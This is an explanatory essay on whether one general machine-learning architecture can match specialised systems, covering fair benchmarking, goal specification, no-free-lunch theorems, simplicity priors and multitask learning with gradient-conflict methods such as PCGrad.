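# One general architecture or specialised systems, and what a goal representation must contain

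## What does it mean for one architecture to solve many tasks?

Machine learning makes computer programs from examples. To build a program that spots tumours in scans, an engineer collects scans that doctors have labelled and runs a procedure that searches for a rule to fit them. For decades most such programs did one job each, and a program that read scans could not translate French. Since the late 2010s a handful of general designs have spread across the field, and a single chatbot now translates, writes code and answers questions about pictures. This raises the question of whether a general system does a given job as well as one built for it, especially when the job is to draw conclusions from data. It also raises a question about instructions, because a system that can do many things needs some representation of which one to do.

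Here, a task is a kind of problem together with a measure of how well a system has solved it. Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, is a task only once someone specifies how to measure the forecast's error. An architecture is the design of a model before training, including its parts and how they connect. The parts contain weights, which are numbers that usually start out random. Training repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error of its output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have no abilities in common after training on different data.

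Architectures differ in their inductive bias, meaning the patterns a learner favours before it sees any data. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of an image, so moving a cat from the left corner to the right moves the network's response without changing it. Other networks ignore the order of their inputs, which suits items with no natural order. A network whose bias fits the problem can be smaller. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites an experiment in which a network that ignores order matched a transformer while using roughly a tenth as many weights. The transformer, the architecture behind most current chatbots, has weaker biases.

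A foundation model is one that engineers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks. They can adapt it by fine-tuning, which changes its weights by training it further on data from one task. In-context learning uses examples in the input instead and does not change the weights. For example, a user can paste in ten customer complaints with their categories and an eleventh without one, and the model supplies the missing category by following the pattern. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. It might run some code, read the output and then decide what to run next.

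### Three meanings of "one architecture"

The claim that one architecture can solve many tasks may mean that the tasks share a design, a set of weights, or only an entry point. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Shared design is the most modest claim. Engineers use one architecture and one training procedure, train from scratch on each task, and get good results each time. One example is Dreamer, a system that learns to play games and control simulated robots. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with the same hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the size of each training step, that engineers normally adjust by hand for a new problem. Dreamer trains one network, called a world model, to predict what will follow from an action, a second to rate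 the predicted outcomes, and a third to pick actions. Fixed settings tend to fail when rewards are around 1 in one game and around 10,000 in another. Dreamer handles this partly by compressing large numbers with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which barely changes values near zero and turns 10,000 into about 9.2.

The claim that one architecture solves many tasks can be assessed by counting the tasks on which the unchanged design matches specialists tuned by experts. Dreamer's results are good but uneven. It beat the powerful MuZero algorithm on 57 Atari games but only equalled PPG, a tuned algorithm, on 16 games with randomised levels. With two hours of play per Atari game, EfficientZero, a more elaborate specialist, still held the record. These results don't show whether a single trained copy of Dreamer could do two of the tasks, and Hafner and colleagues list a single world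 model across domains as future work.

A claim of shared weights is much stronger, because it means that the same trained parameters serve every task without retraining. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) uses "generalist" in this sense, for one model that handles different types of data and different tasks. Gato, an early example from 2022, is a single large network trained on expert demonstrations of many tasks. As Hafner and colleagues point out, this method works only where expert demonstrations are available. To judge a claim about shared weights, researchers need to compare one model trained on all the tasks with separate models trained on each, task by task. Results on tasks that were absent from the joint training also matter.

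With a shared entrance, the user sees one system and specialised parts do the work behind it. GPT-5 had this form when OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them for each question. (A mixture of experts puts a similar router inside a single network.) OpenAI already planned to merge the parts into one model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that some months later OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and subscribers on the $5 plan, who now get the fast model by default. Meanwhile, businesses have been making more use of routing. Business Standard's *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model* describes NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, which can change models mid-job, so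 that a strong model works out how to fix a bug and a cheaper one edits the code. In NVIDIA's internal benchmarks, this keeps frontier-level accuracy at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

A good score for such a system doesn't show which part produced it. Rezaee distinguishes directing specialised tools from replacing them. When a language model calls a forecasting program, the model organises the forecast, but the program computes it. Removing a part tests how much it contributes. Rezaee reports that Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems and tested what was left on thirteen data sets. The stripped versions did better in most comparisons and needed as little as a thousandth of the time. A design that looks general can also include specialised features. SaProt, a language model for proteins, reads its input as a sequence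 of symbols like any other language model, but its designers added symbols that encode the protein's three-dimensional shape.

### What a fair contest must hold equal

When a general model beats a specialist at the same task, we can credit its architecture only if nothing else explains the result. Published comparisons often don't rule out other explanations carefully. Rezaee checked the twelve comparisons his review relies on most. Only four reported or controlled the computing budget, and in an overlapping group of four, one side had information that the other lacked.

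Data is the most obvious thing to equalise. SimKGC, a text-based system that fills gaps in databases of facts, outperformed older methods that use only the links between facts, but it also had written descriptions of the entities, which they lacked. Leaked test data gives a similar advantage, and Rezaee cites audits that found contamination in four of eight widely used benchmarks for tables. The amount of data can also reverse a result. Language models do best when a table has only a few labelled rows, and fall behind tree-based methods as more rows are labelled.

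*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison between encoders, language models that read a text in both directions, and decoders, which read left to right and generate text. Each pair of models had the same data, size and training recipe, and differed only in reading direction and training objective. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even after the researchers had trained the decoder further on an encoder's objective. Decoders were better at generating text. The decoders that had appeared to be overtaking encoders on leaderboards for encoders' own tasks were generally larger and had trained for longer.

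When one side of a comparison consists of several models, its parameters can be counted per model or in total. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) compares networks that grade a chatbot's answers. One network of 400 million parameters, trained on chat, reasoning and safety together, scored 75.6, while three separate networks of the same size, one for each subject, scored 86.4. The specialists had 1.2 billion parameters in total, but they did not need that advantage to win in this case, because specialists of 150 million parameters each, 450 million in total, also beat the joint network.

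Giving a general model and a specialist equal training data can leave them with unequal training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the general model has had a hundred times as much compute, its better performance may show only that more training helps. But equalising compute can make the amounts of data unequal. *Accordion* (2026) compares one language model that can run at several depths, by repeating some of its layers, with specialists that each run at a single depth. (These specialise in how much compute they use to run rather than in a subject, but the same problem arises.) When every model trains on 80 billion tokens, or word fragments, a shallow specialist uses less compute than the shared model, so matching their compute means training the specialist on more text. No single rule equalises both data and compute, so it is sensible to report both comparisons,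 as *Accordion* does. At the middle depth, the shared model stayed close to its specialist under either rule. At the greatest depth, it beat the compute-matched specialist by a tiny margin of 0.0068 nats, the unit of prediction error.

Tuning is easier to overlook, because researchers tend to work hardest on their own method. The best measurements of its effect come from studies of optimizers, the procedures that adjust weights during training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested eleven and found that most of the claimed advantages over AdamW, the standard choice, disappeared after a fair search over settings. At 1.2 billion parameters, even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that the bias can also run the other way, since a new method run with AdamW's settings may look worse than it is.

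The same thing has happened in comparisons between foundation models and specialists. Autoregression, a century-old forecasting method, predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past ones. An earlier automated version used at most five past values and did poorly. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) raised that limit to 512, and the method matched or beat every open time-series foundation model they tested. Those models date from 2024, so the result is better evidence about weak baselines than about forecasting today.

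A system can become more accurate by computing for longer on each question, and a team of models usually computes for longer than one model. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion at comparable budgets. Merging the drafts of several agents scored 71.4%, against 68.7% for one model that answers many times and takes a vote.

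Both can be right, since the tasks and budgets differ. *PACE* (2026) re-examines Tran and Kiela's figures and finds that the winner depends on the budget even there. At 100 thinking tokens, teams of debating agents led single agents by an average of 0.077, though that limit cut off the reasoning of both. At 500 tokens that lead disappeared, and from 1,000 to 10,000 the single agents were ahead by 0.023 to 0.035.

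The cheaper choice also depends on how much the system will be used. If a specialist costs F more to train and saves c on every answer, it becomes cheaper overall after F/c answers. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, compares a 1-billion-parameter model that had specialist text in its training data from the start with a general 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned afterwards. The small model costs more to train but less to run, and becomes cheaper overall after about 1 trillion tokens of use. It outperformed the larger model only on mathematical proofs. On music notation it closed 81% of the gap between a generally trained 1-billion model and the 3-billion one, and on chemistry 23%. In *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), a computer vision paper, the general model needs training only once, whereas the specialists need training again for each place where they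 will operate. An owner with one busy site may therefore be better off with a specialist, while a general model may suit someone with a thousand sites that each get little use.

A contest over many tasks needs one more decision, about how to add up the scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)],

where f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q says how often each task comes up. Everything then hangs on Q. Take a general model that scores 0.8 on every task and a specialist that scores 0.95 on forecasting and 0.1 on the rest. The specialist has the higher average once forecasting makes up more than about 82% of the work.

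### One data set, four requests

An analyst has one data set on 2,000 patients with high blood pressure, half of whom took a new drug and half an old one. It includes each patient's age, dose, and blood pressure before and after treatment. She may want to predict the next patient's blood pressure, and she can check her predictions against patients outside the data. She may want to estimate how much more the new drug lowers blood pressure on average. She can't observe that number in any single patient, so she has to judge the method, for example by whether its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. She may want to simulate a larger trial with artificial patients, who should vary as real ones do. Or she may want to test whether chance alone could plausibly produce a difference as large as the one she sees, while limiting how often the test gives a false alarm.

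Suppose she has a system that has learned the data perfectly. For patients of a given age and dose, it has the correct distribution of blood pressure, with mean μ and variance σ². If she wants a prediction that will be scored by squared error, the best output is μ, with an expected error of σ². If she wants a simulated patient, the right output is a random draw from the distribution. A random draw used as a prediction has an expected squared error of 2σ², twice the minimum, and a simulated trial that gives every such patient a blood pressure of μ has no variation among them. More data or a better architecture would not prevent these mistakes, because the system has already learned the data perfectly and only lacks a specification of which output she wants.

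The system also needs a criterion for when the task is done, and the instruction "Find out whether the drug works" doesn't supply one. Suppose the drugs are equally good and the system, free to choose its own analyses, tests for a difference in 20 separate groups of patients with a 5% false-alarm rate in each. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, so an agent that stops at the first positive result will announce a false discovery about 64% of the time. An agent that runs only the comparison the analyst chose in advance will do so 5% of the time.

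A specialist rarely faces this problem, because its builder settled the matter. A forecasting program outputs forecasts, and the error measure that shaped its weights already says what a good one is. Merge four such programs into one system and the choice has to come from outside, with each request. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this into the definition of a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its next action:

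a_t ∼ π(· | h_t, g).

Here a_t is the action at time t, h_t is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and g is the task, which specifies the goal. Without g, the agent could not tell the analyst's four requests apart, because the data and history would be the same for each, and so would the distribution over actions. Zhu assumes that g is supplied from outside, along with a reward function r_g that scores progress towards it, and adds that designing the reward is a separate engineering problem. A robot's reward might count success, time, energy or safety. The analyst's would have to distinguish an accurate forecast from an interval that reflects the real uncertainty, and penalise the nineteen extra tests.

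## Do mathematical theorems rule out a universal learner?

Any set of examples fits many rules that predict different things about the next example, so every learner needs an inductive bias, which determines the rule it picks. An engineer can choose a bias that suits a specialised system's one task, but a general system needs a bias that works on all its tasks, or a way to choose among several biases. The no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, compare all possible biases, and people often cite them as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist.

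### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the version for learning, which concerns errors on inputs absent from the training data. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each has a lower expected error than the other on the same number of problems. If every possible problem counts equally, all algorithms have the same average error. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give that average as (k − 1)/k for k possible labels, so on average every algorithm is wrong half the time with two labels and 90% of the time with ten.

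In a small example, four points lie in a row, each labeled yes (Y) or no (N), and a learner receives the first three labels and predicts the fourth. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings. For any first three labels, exactly two labelings match, one ending in Y and one in N. Any rule is therefore right in 8 of the 16, whether it copies the third label, reverses it or always predicts Y.

Now suppose that the label changes at most once along the row, as it would if the points were rising temperatures and the label recorded whether a metal had melted. Eight labelings remain: YYYY, NNNN, YNNN, NYYY, YYNN, NNYY, YYYN and NNNY. Copying the third label is right in six of them and fails only in the last two. In the other eight labelings, which have two or three changes, copying is right only twice, so the result is consistent with the theorem. Copying is a good rule for someone who has reason to expect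 few changes.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A search algorithm might look for the cheapest of a million factory schedules by trying one, seeing its cost and using the costs so far to decide what to try next. Let f be a function that assigns a cost to every schedule, and d the sequence of costs that an algorithm finds in m different trials. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

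Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible cost functions. If all of them count equally, the costs of schedules already tried carry no information about the rest. An algorithm that deliberately moves towards expensive schedules then finds cheap ones as often as an algorithm that moves towards cheap ones.

Both results depend on averaging uniformly over problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under a uniform average, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

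Wolpert doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely either. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average as a tool for proving other things. His main point is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches P(f), the probability that each problem f comes up. Showing that P(f) is not uniform doesn't favour any particular algorithm, because a parallel theorem holds for the average over all possible distributions P(f). In the four-point example, knowing that the labels follow a pattern isn't enough to justify copying the third label, because the labels might always alternate, and then copying would fail every time.

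Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several algorithms on held-out data and choosing the one that does best. Averaged over all problems, this works no better than choosing the one that does worst. Hardly anyone would choose the worst, so scientists must be assuming something about which problems occur. Wolpert says nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

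Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a learning procedure whose only input is data must have a built-in bias, and that no such procedure can be universal. But many standard algorithms also take a second input, a model, which is the set of rules to consider. Learning theory can show that such an algorithm will do nearly as well as the best rule in whichever set it is given. Many tasks can therefore share one procedure, but somebody has to supply a suitable set of rules for each. A universal learner would need a single set that suits nearly every task.

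### Simplicity as a universal bias

Lattimore and Hutter propose a preference for simple rules, in the spirit of Occam's razor. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. A short program can print a million ones, but a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program about a million bits long, which in effect contains the record. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant. Simple strings are rare, because at most one string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than itself. For example, no more than one in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems that have no pattern to find.

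Solomonoff induction, which dates from 1964, turns the preference into a method of prediction. Each program p, with a length of ℓ(p) bits, gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)). The weight of a string x is the total for all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

The method predicts the next symbol by comparing the weights of the possible continuations. Suppose only two programs reproduce the data so far, a 10-bit program that continues with 1 and a 13-bit program that continues with 0. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9.

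Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm beats guessing if problems come up with probabilities given by M, suitably normalised, but they call this result extremely weak because the advantage may be tiny. They prove a stronger guarantee for an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with all its training labels. When labels are available for a small, randomly chosen fraction of a large set of inputs, and the inputs themselves are simple to describe, the algorithm's error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the true rule in bits and m is the number of labelled inputs. This bound holds whatever the rule is about, so with a rule of 1,000 bits and a million labelled inputs, the error rate is at most about 0.2%.

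It matters that the training data is chosen at random. For example, suppose the label of each four-digit binary string is its first digit. If a learner trains only on the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111, every training label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings, 1000 to 1111.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, weights each by its length, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose later actions the same way. AIXI needs no prior knowledge of its environment, but its goal still comes from outside, as a reward signal.

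No computer can run either method. To compute M(x), a machine would have to determine which programs output x. Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. A machine can keep trying more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it has come to the answer. File compression has the same limitation. A compressed file shows that the data are at least that simple, but a shorter program that produces the data may still exist.

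Planning can be intractable even for an agent that knows exactly how its world works. Suppose an agent has a row of n switches, all off, and can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, which turns all of those off. The switches count upwards in binary, so turning them all on takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 switches. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, for problems described by yes/no facts and actions with conditions and effects, even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. That is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm handles every case. The result concerns the worst case, and many everyday planning problems are easy. It also applies to specialised planners that have to handle the whole class of problems, but not necessarily to those built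 for an easier subclass.

### Do real networks prefer simplicity?

An ideal learner that nobody can build would be of little practical use unless buildable ones resembled it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are simple and that neural networks already prefer simple data. They begin with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take n examples with random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

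CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

CE(p) is the classifier's cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error in nats, K(p) is its complexity in bits, and c is a small constant. Guessing among C classes scores ln C, which is 0.6931 for two classes. With a million randomly labelled examples and δ = 0.01, a 1,000-bit classifier can't get below 0.6924, ignoring c. If a compact classifier does much better than that on a large data set, the labels almost certainly aren't random.

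Real data sets pass this kind of test easily. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB with an ordinary compression program. The same data, randomly shuffled, compressed to 836.7 MB. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 GB and 9.69 GB. That saving is smaller, but uniformly random data would essentially never compress this far.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one network's bias suits many domains. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting "images". Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures did not help, but it still learned to predict the labels. From the compressed size of the trained networks, they calculated upper limits on the error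 rates for new data, and these limits were low enough to account for most of the performance. The experiment shows that a network designed for vision can learn from tables, but not that it matches methods designed for them.

Their tests of language models suggest that, on one measure of complexity, much of the preference for simplicity comes from broad training data rather than the architecture. The measure is the length of the shortest block that produces a sequence when repeated. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each of several sources. Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36, and untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, averaged about 98.00, a statistically clear but very small difference. After training on text, the smallest version they tested averaged 60.81 and the largest 46.34.

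A further experiment combined a small image classifier, GoogLeNet, with a large transformer, either ViT or Swin. GoogLeNet does better on the smaller data sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the transformers do better on the much larger ImageNet. The combination averages the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer so that it is used only where it clearly helps. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

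| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.84 | 75.16 | 69.78 |
| ViT | 72.02 | 48.14 | 81.07 |
| Swin | 74.71 | 64.20 | 83.58 |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.86 | 71.99 | 81.09 |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.76 | 75.36 | 83.15 |

The combinations come close to the better network in every case except CIFAR-100, where adding ViT lowers the score by about three points. But each combination contains both networks, and its weights differ from one data set to the next. Combining the networks is a single method for choosing between specialists, and it doesn't show that one set of weights can replace them.

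Such a choice needs surprisingly little data. If someone picks the best of N models using n held-out examples, then with probability 1 − δ its true error exceeds its measured error by at most

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For 100 million models, 20,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to 2.4 percentage points (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4). The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Wolpert's more basic objection is that guarantees of this general kind hold the problem fixed and average over the data sets it might produce, whereas a practitioner has one data set and doesn't know the problem. Applying such a guarantee to the practitioner's situation requires an assumption about P(f).

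He similarly complains that earlier attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field to which Kolmogorov complexity belongs, simply assume a particular P(f). Lattimore and Hutter admit that simplicity is still a bias, and Goldblum and colleagues admit that nobody can prove mathematically what real data sets are like. So both sides agree that learning requires an assumption. They differ over how much the theorems matter once there is good evidence for such an assumption, and Goldblum and colleagues think the theorems "should play no part" in choosing a model. The critics are right that the theorems don't rule out a learner that does well on most problems people care about. But specialised biases can still be useful even with a general preference for simplicity, since a learner that starts with the right assumptions about its task may need far fewer examples.

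### When one model can match every specialist

An engineer usually has a particular list of tasks in mind and wants to know whether one model can do each as well as a model trained for that task alone. Dalla Riva (2026) proves in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that it can under a certain condition.

The theorem starts from a finite set of world states, such as the possible conditions of a patient. The model has an internal code that keeps some states apart and merges others. If it merges two states that call for different answers, the best it can do is give a blend of the two. For a code X, the lowest achievable prediction error is

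L = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X),

where W is the state, C the question and Y the answer. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the state exactly. The second is the excess loss, which measures the relevant information that the code has thrown away. It is zero only if the code never merges states that the questions distinguish.

Dalla Riva shows that if one model has zero excess loss on an equal mixture of several tasks, it has zero excess loss on each of them, so no specialist can beat it on any. Excess loss is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero on every task.

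Suppose patients are old or young and take a high or a low dose, with all four combinations equally common. The answers in one task depend only on dose, and those in another only on age. A specialist in the first task can merge old and young patients without increasing its loss on that task. It can then only answer "50%" to a yes/no question whose answer is determined by age, giving a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the minimum is zero. A general model that distinguishes all four combinations has zero excess loss on both tasks. It needs four codes where each specialist needs two, so a model with too little capacity can't meet the condition.

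The condition assumes much more than capacity. The weights must be the same for every task, which permits in-context learning and mixtures of experts but excludes a separately fine-tuned copy for each task. The model must also turn its code into the best possible answers, but a real network may encode a distinction and fail to use it. Most importantly, the theorem is about a model that has already reached zero excess loss, and it doesn't show that training will produce one. Nobody could check whether a large commercial model has reached it, because that would mean testing the model in practically every context.

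Training does not push a model to keep a distinction that the training data never require. Dalla Riva trained small transformers on program code in Lisp, a language full of brackets, and measured how much more predictable correct code was to them than code with its brackets shuffled. The score was −0.002 when all the training code had its brackets removed, 0.46 when a tenth of the training mix kept them, and 0.78 when all of it did.

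Experiments are needed to determine how close a general model comes to zero excess loss on real tasks, and how much data and computing it needs to get there. They are also needed to determine what happens when another task is added while the excess loss is still above zero, as it is for any model trained in practice. The new task may teach the model distinctions that help with the old tasks, or it may compete with them for the same weights.

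## When does learning many tasks together help, and when does it hurt?

Multitask learning trains one model on several tasks at once, so that the tasks share some or all of its weights. In the most common design, each input passes through shared layers that turn it into a list of numbers, its representation. Every task also has a small network of its own, called a head, which turns the representation into an answer. Each head's error gives a loss, and training reduces the weighted sum

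L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K,

where L_k is the loss on task k and w_k is a coefficient that sets how much the task counts. A head changes only in response to errors on its own task, but the shared layers change in response to errors on all of them.

Learning tasks together is a much older idea than foundation models. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, used it to estimate which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to stay at home. His data covered 14,199 patients, with 30 measurements available before admission, such as age and pulse, and 35 laboratory results that usually arrive too late to use as inputs. Caruana trained the network to predict these results alongside risk, then ignored the extra outputs after training. The network made 6% to 12% fewer errors than one trained on risk alone, depending on how many patients it had to declare low-risk, although only three of the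 five differences were statistically significant.

### Why sharing can help

If the risk of death and a blood test result both depend on how far the infection has spread, each is a noisy sign of the spread. A network that learns to predict both can average out some of the noise, as if it had data from more patients. The clearer signal also makes it easier to tell which of the 30 inputs matter. Caruana describes two further effects. A feature may be hard to learn from one task but easy to learn from another, and training on both can put it in the shared layers, where both tasks can use it. When several representations would suit a task equally well, joint training tends to find one that also suits the other tasks.

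Extra outputs might also help for reasons unrelated to what their labels contain, such as adding noise that keeps the network from memorising its examples. To check, Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the training cases, so that a patient was matched with someone else's blood test results. The advantage disappeared, which means it had come from the information in the labels. The networks were tiny by current standards, with 64 hidden units in the pneumonia experiment, but the shuffle test would work just as well on a large model.

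Learning theory gives a rough idea of how much data sharing can save. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, considers n related tasks that can all use the same features. The number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

a + b/n,

where a is the cost of learning a task when the right features are already known and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, and constant factors are ignored, a task learned alone needs 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 200. Adding tasks spreads the cost of finding the features, but no number of tasks brings the requirement below 100.

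Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, prove a similar result for prediction error. With T tasks and n examples of each, their bound on the average excess error has a term for learning the representation, typically of order 1/√(nT), and a term for learning the heads, typically of order 1/√n. Only the first shrinks as T grows. Excess error is the gap between the model's error and the lowest error that any shared representation of the chosen kind could achieve, so a model may have low excess error and still perform badly if no single representation suits all the tasks. Maurer and colleagues describe the existence of a good shared representation as a "hope" rather than an assumption.

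### When tasks pull the shared weights in different directions

Negative transfer means that a model does worse on a task because it also trained on others. One explanation is that the tasks' gradients conflict. A task's gradient lists how fast its loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) say that two gradients conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. A small training step on one task alone then raises the other task's loss.

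Suppose a model has two shared weights and is trained on two tasks, whose gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The gradients conflict because their dot product is negative (−1). If training changes the weights by −ηd, where η is small, the loss on task k falls by about η(g_k · d). When d is the average of the two gradients, (0, 0.5), the loss on task 2 falls by about 0.5η, but task 1 makes no first-order progress because g₁ · d = 0.

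Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (0.5, 0.5)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁ = (0, 1).

PCGrad then adds the projected gradients, which gives (0.5, 1.5). This step lowers the loss on task 1 by 0.5η and the loss on task 2 by η. Because PCGrad adds gradients, the fair comparison is with the plain sum of the original gradients, (0, 1), which also lowers task 2's loss by η but leaves task 1's unchanged. Part of the gain comes from the projected step being about 1.6 times as long as the plain one. The projected step also equals 2g₁ + 1.5g₂, so weighting the tasks by 2 and 1.5 would have given the same step without any projection.

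Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between task gradients does no harm by itself, because the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes its task improve less, and the other task deteriorate more, than the gradients predict. In their robot control experiments, their method, PCGrad, raised performance by more than 30 percentage points.

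Even in theory, PCGrad can stop training while the model is still poor, because projection reduces two gradients to zero if they point in exactly opposite directions. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad works well in practice only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always right.

### Special methods against a well-tuned sum

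By 2022 there were many such methods, and two groups tested whether they beat an ordinary weighted sum. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared them with a plain sum, in which every task has a weight of 1, combined with standard techniques against overfitting. None of the methods consistently did better than this on images or simulated robots. PCGrad was also about 35 times slower on a data set of faces with 40 tasks, because it computes a separate gradient for each task. On 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

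Kurin and colleagues think that Yu and colleagues' robot baseline did badly because it didn't put the tasks' rewards on a common scale. They also prove that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the tasks' gradients by factors that change from step to step. They suggest that such methods help mostly by reducing overfitting, which ordinary techniques do with less computation.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the coefficients, and plotted the error on one language against the error on the other. The results formed a curve on which a model could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Every special method landed on this curve, so choosing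 a fixed mix could have given the same result.

Computing separate gradients slowed training from 11.5 steps a second to 4.8. For about the same slowdown, Xin and colleagues could train a model four times as deep on a plain weighted sum of the losses, and it was better at both languages. This suggests that much of the competition between the two languages was for model capacity, and that extra computing helps more when used to train a larger model than to adjust gradients.

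These results depend on tuning, as the optimizer comparisons in the first section did. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across a coarse search of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, as across reruns of the same settings with different random numbers. A new method could easily look better than an old one just because of the learning rates chosen.

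The coefficients need tuning too. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained a network on three tasks using street scenes from the Cityscapes data set. On labelling each pixel by type of object, a network trained on that task alone scored 66.7. The joint network scored 54.2 with equal coefficients and 66.3 with the best of the 20 sets they tried. Averaged over the three tasks, the joint network was 10.6% worse than separate networks when the coefficients were equal and 1.4% better when it used the best set.

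Kurin and colleagues had found equal coefficients competitive on the same data set. But they compared equal coefficients with special methods rather than with separate networks, and they allowed themselves a different saved version of the model for each measure, which hides some of the competition between tasks. Equal coefficients are therefore a risky default, even though a weighted sum is often good enough. Yang and colleagues also found that the best coefficients made the tasks' gradients similar in size. Coefficients can't change the angle between two gradients, so choosing them well removed nearly all the harm on Cityscapes without dealing with conflict in direction. Their method estimates good coefficients during the first part of a training run and then keeps them constant, which avoids a search over many runs.

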